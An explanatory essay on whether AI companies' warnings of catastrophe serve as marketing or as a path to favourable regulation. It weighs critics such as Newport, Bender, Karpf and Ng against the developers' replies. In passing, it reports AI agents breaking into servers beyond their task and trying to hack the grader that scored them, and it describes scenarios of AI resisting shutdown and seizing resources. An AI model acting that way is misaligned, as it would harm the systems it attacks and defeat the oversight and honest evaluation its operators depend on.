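# Criti-hype: Do AI Developers' Warnings of Catastrophe Work as Marketing?

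## What criti-hype means and what AI developers have warned of

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that depends on exaggerated claims about its power and spreads them further. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 to describe a bad habit of academics and journalists. Since 2023 critics have also applied the word to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leaders of these companies have said publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. Their critics say these warnings are a kind of advertising, or a way to steer regulation.

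Companies rarely warn that their own products could kill customers, and those that do are usually required to by law, as with cigarette packets, but AI developers give such warnings voluntarily. On September 23, 2026, executives from three leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that they "pleaded" with the UN to regulate the technology they have been designing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which he found it "somewhat awkward", as the head of an AI company, to name AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

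### Vinsel's word and Brock's phrase

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a study of the expectations around human-level AI, describes hype as a period of rising attention and promises that drives investment and often ends in disappointment. Hype always benefits some people and harms others. Some people have more power than others to create it, and charismatic leaders often champion it.

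Vinsel noticed that a technology's opponents can also hype it. In *The postman always rings twice*, Horning summarizes the complaint that critics take at face value what developers and entrepreneurs promise about self-driving cars, genetic engineering or blockchain, then repeat the promises as certain dooms. One of Vinsel's examples is social media. Companies that sell targeted advertising tell their clients that the ads are remarkably good at changing what people do, while critics tell the public that the ads control users' minds. Both groups are making the same doubtful factual claim, so the critics in effect vouch for the ads even though they oppose the companies selling them.

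Vinsel's explanation for the habit is partly money. Funders pay for research on the ethics of "emerging" technologies, so researchers attach themselves to speculative risks. Vinsel returned to the theme in 2024: NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports his objection that academics who publicly decry technology's harms often go on to study hyped inventions that are not yet in wide use and so are not yet hurting people. *Research as Resistance* (2025), a paper on research into human-computer interaction, brings the charge home to its own field. Academics can gain from a hype cycle much as early investors do, and even their worries feed a conversation with the technology's valuation at its center. (The paper does not conclude that critics should keep quiet.)

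In 2019, the historian David Brock coined a related phrase, "wishful worries", for problems it would be nice to have, since having them would mean that the technology worked. He contrasted them with the "actual agonies" that people already suffer. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) gives an example. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. If lawmakers acted on that fear and banned the software at protests, employers could still use it on job applicants, and police could still use it in other investigations. Worse, the ban would lend official support to the makers' claim that their software can read emotions, a claim with little science behind it.

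Sharma's argument depends on the software not working. Anyone who wants to call extinction a wishful worry has to show something similar about frontier AI, and that has become much harder. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three other organizations during testing. Nobody died, and these incidents were far from extinction, but the models were able to do the kind of thing critics fear.

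### From critics to executives

According to Horning, people then began applying the word to fears of an all-powerful AI gone rogue as OpenAI rose to prominence, on the grounds that such fears distract from automation and from bias in data. This is still roughly Vinsel's use, in which outsiders believe the industry's marketing. Vice's introduction to Vinsel's post included the sellers themselves, saying that technology could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

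By May 2023, critics were accusing the industry itself of hype. When hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement warning of extinction from AI, Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* collected the replies. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to someone in a quarrel shouting "hold me back!"

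Accusing an executive of criti-hype requires different evidence from accusing an academic critic. An academic engages in criti-hype, in Vinsel's sense, by repeating promoters' exaggerated claims about a feared capability without checking them. Motive hardly matters, and most such academics presumably believe what they write. Little of this applies to Amodei or to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody can accuse them of falling for their companies' publicity, since they are responsible for it, and they see test results that outsiders don't. Their accusers have to show that they don't believe their warnings, that they give them in order to sell, or that customers and investors respond to the warnings.

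A warning also doesn't have to be exaggerated to work as marketing, because an accurate one could still bring in business. Evidence that a fear is overblown may therefore show that a journalist who repeated it spread hype, but it does little to establish that an executive's warning is marketing.

### The warnings, and what the speakers had to sell

The warnings describe two routes to extinction. In one, AI systems become able to improve themselves, pursue aims their makers never intended, and grow too capable for people to correct or stop. In the other, people remain in control of AI, but a rogue state or small group uses it to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. ABC11 reports that there is no consensus on how likely any such scenario is. The worry is older than the AI industry. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans.

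The main statements in the dispute are these.

- 2015: In February Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A few months later he joked at a conference that AI would probably end the world, but that great companies would come first. OpenAI did not exist until December of that year, and it began as a nonprofit with no product. Altman did have a business interest in start-ups, though.
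- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk, who had incorporated a rival AI company that same month and stood to gain if OpenAI stood still. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.
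- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued the one-sentence statement. It opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among the more than 350 signers were Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. OpenAI was by then selling ChatGPT subscriptions, Anthropic had released its model Claude, and Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own software. Geoffrey Hinton, perhaps the best-known signer, had just left Google.
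- September 2026: On September 12, days after Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman agreed and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". The UN briefing followed eleven days later. Anthropic was selling Claude and was about two months from selling its shares to the public. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. Musk's company was renting data-center capacity to Anthropic, a major customer.

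In 2023, the leaders of the big developers signed a one-sentence statement that asked them for no specific action, after declining to sign a letter that would have paused their work for six months. A cynic would say they backed only the warning that required nothing of them. Their choice also fits the reason Amodei has since given, that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time. He argued that models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, and that studying their alignment (whether an AI's aims match what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria".

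By September 2026 the warnings had become more specific and, in the scale of harm they described, more modest. Amodei's essay dwells on the Hugging Face break-in, where a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is far short of extinction.

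Employees as well as executives were now speaking publicly. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The signers included John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI.

### Four questions that the dispute runs together

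People who argue about these warnings are often answering different questions. There are at least four:

- Is the warning true? The evidence is technical: what the models can do, what they do when nobody is steering them, and how well safeguards hold.
- Does the speaker believe it? What a person said before there was money in it bears on this, and so does what they say in private.
- Did the speaker intend it to sell something, or to win a favorable rule? This needs evidence of purpose, which outsiders seldom get.
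- Does it in fact sell? Buyers and investors settle this one, whatever the speaker had in mind.

Most of the warnings are conditional, which complicates the question of whether they are true. In a follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Such a warning is hard to refute, because if catastrophe never comes, the speaker can credit the precautions.

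President Trump's reply to the September warnings shows how easily the questions merge. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he called the risks a "hoax," which means both that the danger is unreal and that somebody made it up on purpose. Trump also asked why AI bosses would ever want to be regulated, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. That is a fair question, but it is about intent. So is the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya's claim, quoted by Berkowitz, that Amodei's essay makes the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. Even if he is right about who would gain, that doesn't change how likely the botnet is.

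Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, separated the questions more than most when he wrote about the May 2023 statement for Undark. He knew many of the signers and thought most of them were genuinely concerned. He thought the risk was low, because he saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it. He also thought the statement helped the industry, writing that "Doomsaying is great marketing." After the break-ins of July 2026, it is harder to say that there is no path at all, even though, as ABC11 notes, people had disabled some of the guardrails in those tests. But Calo could be quite wrong about the danger and still be right about the signers' sincerity and the statement's marketing value.

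An older case, from the chemical industry, shows why a motive can't settle whether a warning is true. In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. After years of disputing the science, the company supported international limits on these gases in 1986. It was also working on substitutes, and the limits would create buyers for them. Even if DuPont's managers cared only about that market, the ozone layer was still thinning. British scientists, who didn't sell refrigerants, had measured the loss over Antarctica. The warning was both true and good for business, and a false alarm would probably have created a worse market for substitutes.

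Motive still affects how far to trust someone's word, and this is a harder problem for AI than it was for ozone. Independent scientists could measure ozone for themselves, but much of the evidence about frontier models is held by the companies that issue the warnings, so outsiders often have to rely on an interested party. Amodei's September plan offered a partial remedy. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, ongoing access like an employee's, with the job of checking its safety practices and reporting incidents. Without such access, a reader who distrusts Amodei can reasonably discount what he says about his own models, but doing so leaves the reader short of evidence and doesn't show that the models are safe.

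## The argument that warnings of catastrophe advertise AI

According to the advertising argument, warnings of catastrophe raise demand or investment by implying that the product is immensely powerful. Richard Seymour makes this argument bluntly in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), which came out about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The essay's summary says that when insiders warn that their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment."

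Critics were already making a similar argument in 2023. After the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* discussed two of the most vocal people warning of an AI apocalypse, Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange. It suggested a cynic might notice that the warnings kept both men in the press and made them look like futurist gurus, which "isn't exactly a bad return on investment." It added that both men might also believe what they were saying.

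### From the end of the world to office work

Critics seldom write the whole inference out. Put together from their statements, it has four steps, and each step has its own audience.

1. The product could end civilization. Journalists are the audience here, because a company that says this about itself is news.
2. Anything that could end civilization must be extraordinarily capable. This appeals to talented engineers, who would like to work on the most important technology in history.
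3. Something so capable deserves enormous investment. Investors hear that the prize is far bigger than an ordinary software market.
4. If it could outwit the whole human race, it can surely do office work. This step is for the managers who decide what a business buys.

Jones (2026) writes in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull The Plug, that companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the press coverage that AI executives get for scary predictions. According to the subtitle of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, by the tech critic Paris Marx (2026), stories of rogue agents escaping "generate press and impress potential investors." The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), says that AI companies promise investors AIs "that can do your job," with your boss keeping half of your salary and the AI company getting the other half.

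The sales pitch Doctorow describes doesn't depend on warnings of catastrophe, though. A company can tell investors directly that its product will replace clerks, so the argument needs an explanation of what the warnings add.

The fourth step is also the weakest logically, because something can be dangerous without being useful to a business. Plutonium could kill a great many people, but an ordinary office has no use for it. In the loss-of-control scenario that AI executives describe, however, AI defeats humanity by planning, persuading, writing code and working for long stretches without supervision, and employers pay people for exactly those abilities. The bioweapon scenario makes the product look less impressive, since it requires only an AI that can teach biology well and a user who wants to kill people.

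The inference also depends on an audience that believes AI is powerful but discounts the warning that it may be uncontrollable. An investor who took extinction literally would have little reason to buy shares, and a manager who expected an AI agent to slip out of control wouldn't let it run the payroll. The inference alone can't show that buyers and investors believe only part of the warning, but experiments can test whether they do.

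Smaller fears may sell better. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and thinks it has worked brilliantly. Yet she also wrote, in April, that the existential kind of doom Altman talked about in 2023 had become passé, and that he and his peers had moved on to new bogeymen. A warning that AI is about to upend a particular industry skips the first three steps and goes straight to the people who run that industry. (The existential kind was back in the headlines by September.)

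Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is perhaps the best evidence for the charge. It warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors and people may lose control of them. It also includes much that would interest customers. Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding. At one research task, making the training of a small AI model run faster, Claude had gone "from super helpful to superhuman in under a year."

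This is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. A company that wanted only to warn people about self-improving AI would have to publish much the same numbers, because they are the evidence for the warning. An outsider therefore can't tell a sincere warning from an advertisement by its contents. Anthropic also qualified its strongest figure, an eightfold increase, by noting that it almost certainly overstates the true gain.

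### How capable the critics think AI is

Critics who call the warnings advertising agree that they are good for business, but disagree a great deal about the technology. Some hold views that the others would not want to be associated with.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna start from the view that the products are poor. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote that paper, and Hanna directs research at Gebru's institute. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that its references to powerful digital minds exaggerated what the systems could do and so misled the public.

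Hanna and Bender developed the point in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in early 2024. They called language models "enormous Magic 8 Balls," after the fortune-telling toy, because people frame their prompts as questions and interpret the output as answers. They wrote that the models have no understanding of what their text means, "let alone the ability to reason," and described much of the research that suggests otherwise as junk science. OpenAI, for example, had claimed that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, but it refused to describe the data, so nobody could check the claim.

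In their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that AI's boosters and doomers both expect an all-powerful machine and differ only over whether it will save us or kill us. Bender was still making this argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that AI companies' alarms were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power," according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

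If these three are right that the products don't work, the companies badly need the warnings, because demonstrations won't win them many customers. They have to talk instead about what the products might become.

Seymour's objection is more philosophical. He accepts that a calculator or an AI can far outdo people at specific tasks, but he denies that a language model has goals, any more than a thermostat does. It is a fixed function that runs whenever somebody uses it. Researchers may find it convenient to speak of an AI's goals because this predicts its behavior, but in Seymour's view such a goal is only a regularity they have observed in the output, and it can't cause anything. The extinction story needs goals that do cause things, because a machine with one bad aim is supposed to acquire others, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. He argues that criti-hype exploits the confusion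 between goals that researchers use to predict behavior and goals that cause it.

He may be right that nothing inside the model wants anything, but the danger may not depend on that, because a system can gather resources without wanting them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face may have wanted nothing, which made no difference to the owners of the servers.

Seymour also departs from cruder versions of the charge by granting that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and publicly backed Coxon, "really believe all they say in good faith." Marx is more suspicious and doubts that the industry's leaders can be trusted to describe where their technology is going. He thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

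Jones, by contrast, thinks AI could be dangerous. He sees no evidence of recursive self-improvement and is rude about the round numbers researchers give for the probability of extinction, but he says that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure. He objects that executives' false alarms make real dangers harder to believe. Five months after her column on fear as a sales pitch, Olson responded to Amodei's plan to slow AI development with a column headlined *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026). Her two columns are consistent, because one can think both that a company profits from a warning and that the warning should be stronger.

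### Newport's dilemma

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, makes a version of the charge that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. He finally lost patience after Anthropic's June report. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls this style of publicity "doom trolling" and asks readers to imagine that Ford has published a slick report saying its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames. Ford adds that this would be bad, but that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist.

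Newport then offers two possibilities, both of which he considers monstrous. If the companies believe that their products might destroy the economy or the species, he argues, the only moral response is to stop at once and use every resource they have to stop the other labs as well. If they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a small number of stockholders.

Only the second possibility is an advertising charge. Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) reproduces at length Newport's op-ed in the New York Times. Newport suggests that insincere companies might want to make their technology look powerful as they prepare to sell shares, or to attract engineers from a Silicon Valley culture preoccupied with this kind of doom. He also mentions the investor David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic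 was using fear to obtain rules that would hold back upstart competitors.

A company that sincerely believes its warnings is open to a different criticism, that it continues to develop the technology anyway. Current Affairs makes this criticism in the title *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

The developers' standard reply, which Anthropic had included in the report that provoked Newport, is that one lab pausing alone would accomplish little beyond changing the front-runner. Anthropic also argued that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei made the geopolitical version of the argument in September, saying that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places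 AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." In November he added that where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously."

This is a good reply to someone who only wants Anthropic to shut down, but Newport wanted a company that believes its own warnings to stop and also to lobby as hard as it can to force its rivals to stop. To answer him, the developers have to argue that a company would have less influence over the others if it gave up its models than if it stayed at the frontier. That is plausible, since governments listen to companies that matter and safety researchers need advanced models to study, though it is also what any company would like to believe.

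The disagreement depends on a case that Newport's dilemma leaves out, in which a company thinks that quitting would raise the risk of extinction. To use made-up numbers, a careful company might put that risk at 12 percent if it quits and 10 percent if it stays and builds more safely than its rivals would. Staying then looks right, even though the company thinks that what it is building has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

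The company's defense is still weak, because it depends on a two-point gap between figures that nobody can measure. The company estimates that gap itself and makes a great deal of money if the result favors it. If its presence speeds up the race, the gap could even be in the opposite direction.

The reply that competitors would carry on anyway is also weaker for a company in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as currently winning the AI race. If the leader stops, everyone gains at least the time the second-placed company needs to catch up, whereas the frontier moves on as before if a company at the back stops. The time gained might be only a few months, but Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

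Anthropic's promise to pause alongside others requires little of it for now. Anthropic says a pause would need several labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Tom's Hardware quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as saying of the June report, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down."

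In September, Newport (2026) gave a second answer in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on the alarming kind of AI agent "with essentially zero impact on their projected revenue." An agent, he explains, is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the suggestion. Millions of software developers use such agents without trouble. He argues that the alarming ones belong to a narrow class whose makers give them hacking tools, remove the guardrails and let them run for days without supervision.

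If that is true, a developer can't use competition as an excuse for building them. But it also weakens the charge that the warnings are advertising, because a company that takes these risks for no revenue isn't doing it for money. Newport recognized this a day later in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He allowed that OpenAI's interest in selling shares might have put pressure on it to do well on a hacking test. But the more he talked to people connected to the companies, the more he believed that futurist ideas drove their worst behavior, which in effect moved him from the second half of his dilemma to the first.

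His revenue estimate is doubtful in any case. Few customers want an agent with hacking tools and no guardrails, but many want one that can work for hours on its own, and developers can't easily improve that kind of agent without also learning how to build the hacking agent.

### If the products work

Gebru, Bender and Hanna's version of the charge assumes that AI products are weak, which is now false. Language models can reason well enough to do long, difficult work. According to Anthropic's June report, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later its best model could complete tasks that take 12 hours. METR found that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete tasks that take at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could then measure. The same model found more than ten thousand serious software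 vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use in a security project.

Research shows the same pattern. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, but the agents designed every experiment.

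Skeptics have found faults in the June report. Tom's Hardware points out that when Anthropic compared Claude's research judgment with that of its staff, it deliberately picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. These objections challenge the claim that AI is close to building its own successor, but they don't show that the product is poor, since software companies want to buy faster coding under human direction.

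Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, says AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and this view has not made the magazine friendlier to AI companies. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology, which is too broad a claim for this dispute.

If the models are really capable, the argument loses a premise, and the companies lose much of their supposed motive. A company whose models write most of its own code can show customers that code, so it has less need of a frightening story than a company with a useless product. Warning of catastrophe would be a roundabout way to sell such models, and it risks scaring people off. Newport (2026), in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, treats the companies' announcements that summer as a planned campaign, but judges that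 it failed with the public, who started to ask, "What the hell is going on over in those labs?"

A critic can accept every benchmark and still argue that executives exaggerate when they extrapolate to human extinction, since breaking into a company's servers is a long way from killing eight billion people. Newport holds that language-model agents can do serious damage but that nobody knows how to make them superintelligent. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also rejects Coxon's timetable for extinction, but credits Coxon with showing what people inside the companies think. This version of the charge depends on a forecast, and the speed of progress over the past two years should make anyone cautious about forecasting in either direction.

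Even if an AI system could cause a catastrophe, buyers can be wrong to infer that it can do ordinary work. A hospital manager, for example, could not conclude from the system's ability to threaten humanity that it can read a scan. Anthropic's figures come mostly from software and research, where people can often test whether an answer is right. They are much weaker evidence of how AI performs in a hospital ward. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and that people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes.

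Karpf's version is the hardest to answer because it doesn't depend on weak products or insincere executives. He thinks Amodei means what he says, which he believes "simply cannot be said" of Altman or Musk. But Amodei wrote his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, similarly argues that an extinction warning can also promote the technology's power. Tests of what the models can do are irrelevant to this version. A large commercial sacrifice would count against it, but Karpf sees none in Amodei's plan and says all its proposals benefit Anthropic.

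## The argument that the warnings win developers favourable rules

Karpf's complaint that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic is as much about law as about sales. Critics who argue that warnings of catastrophe help developers obtain rules that suit them, or avoid rules that do not, disagree about which kind of law the developers want.

Critics of industry power think the developers want weak laws. They argue that lawmakers who worry about extinction neglect the harms AI causes now, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and settle for voluntary promises. Philosophers call this the distraction argument. Rivals of the big developers, advocates of open-source AI and several officials in the Trump administration think the developers want strict laws. They allege regulatory capture, in which a large company frightens lawmakers into demanding licenses and paperwork that smaller firms can't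 afford.

The distraction and capture accounts predict different outcomes. If the warnings distract legislators, a legislature that hears a lot about extinction should pass few binding laws, and fewest of all on harms that already have victims. If the warnings help developers capture regulation, the legislature should pass demanding laws, and the big developers should support them and resist exemptions for small firms. A company could want both light rules for the chatbot it sells today and strict rules for the model a rival might train next year. But if a critic counts both weak and strict laws as victories for the developers, no law could disprove the charge.

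### Pulling up the ladder

In May 2023 Altman suggested that the US government issue licenses to those it trusted to train AI responsibly. An article in The Conversation that month quoted Emad Mostaque, then head of the open-source developer Stability AI, who said licenses "are a kinda moat," meaning something that protects a business from competitors. OpenAI seemed to need one, because almost everything involved in building ChatGPT was in published research. A memo that supposedly leaked from Google included the line "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI."

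Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, wrote in an October 29, 2023 post on X, which DailyAI reproduces, that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry." He was gentler with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, saying they were only "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research. So in LeCun's view, lobbyists can use a scientist's warning even when it is honest.

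Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, had a stake in this too. It was giving away its Llama models, and The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that it may have hoped to make them a standard for other companies' software, as Google did with Android. The article adds that LeCun could have worked anywhere and probably believed what he wrote. He has repeated the charge since leaving Meta, which supports that reading. In 2026 he said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal," according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In July Amodei answered such accusations in a post for Anthropic, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," whose files anyone can download and run.

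The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made this argument to Congress in late 2023. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source software. He said they had an interest in "hyping up fear" to obtain licensing or reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Ng also takes a side in this dispute, describing himself as strongly in favor of open source.

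In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, however, Ng (2023) did not doubt that many worried people were sincere. A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng (2024) listed several ways to profit from fear but called any particular person's motives "hard to guess." He said he would rather argue about what a policy does, such as whether it stifles open source. This is the strongest form of the capture charge, because a licensing requirement that drives out small competitors does so even if the people who asked for it were sincere.

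Ng's case depends on the danger being tiny. He offered the senators a rough calculation, which he called hypothetical. He put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10 million over a century, and at those odds licensing would protect only the companies that held licenses.

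Ng based the first figure partly on his belief that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and do no harm. The break-ins of July 2026 make this much less reassuring. If the true risk is much higher than Ng thought, a licensing rule could benefit incumbents and still be worth having.

### What a license costs a small firm

A license is government permission that a company must get before it trains or releases a model. To get one, the company has to run tests, write reports and pay lawyers, and much of that work costs about the same however many customers the company has. The figures below are invented to show the effect, and assume that compliance costs $10 million a year for any developer that has to comply.

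| Developer (invented) | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, firms under $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Medium | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Small | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the small developer spends half its revenue on compliance and probably closes. The large developer is barely affected by the cost and might willingly pay it to get rid of a competitor. With the exemption, the small developer pays nothing. The medium-sized developer still spends 1.7 percent of its revenue, 33 times the large developer's share, but this is unlikely to ruin it.

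A license can exclude developers through delays and conditions as well as cost. A company with products already on sale can wait six months for approval, while a start-up may run out of cash. The conditions can also matter more than the price. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that open-weights models are harder to keep safe because the developer can't revoke access or update the safeguards after release. He is right, but if a regulator licensed only models that their makers could withdraw, it would in effect ban open release, however much a developer could spend on lawyers. Axios notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

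The big developers don't all act on that interest. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weights models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes its warning that relying on a few closed models "weakens competition." *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline. So Google and OpenAI, at least, are not following any joint plan to outlaw open competitors.

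Regulation also matters less as a barrier to competitors than it did in 2023, at least at the frontier. Training the most capable models now takes so much computing power that few companies can attempt it, and those that can afford it can also afford the lawyers they need to comply with the rules. A license would do little to protect Anthropic from Google, but it could do much more to protect both of them from cheaper models that are almost as good. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore most plausible for rules that also cover models well below the frontier.

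### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture came from the White House, in response to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a newsletter essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025). Clark treated AI systems' awareness of their own situation as a symptom of something complex inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict, and he called this "inherently very scary."

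The next day, October 14, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

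Amodei gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which did not mention Sacks. He pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. It makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us."

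His point about customers is weak. A start-up that builds an accounting tool on top of Claude is a customer, while one that trains its own model is a competitor. Anthropic could sensibly want thousands of such customers and no competitors.

The exemption is a much better reply. A company seeking regulatory capture would want the rules to burden small developers, and Anthropic says it asked for them to be exempt. Ng had recommended something similar to the Senate, with duties that grow as a company reaches more people. SB 53 also doesn't require a license, because a developer that publishes its protocol doesn't have to wait for permission. Still, a revenue threshold doesn't help a large company that wants to release open models, and Anthropic's position on one law doesn't show what it wants from other legislatures.

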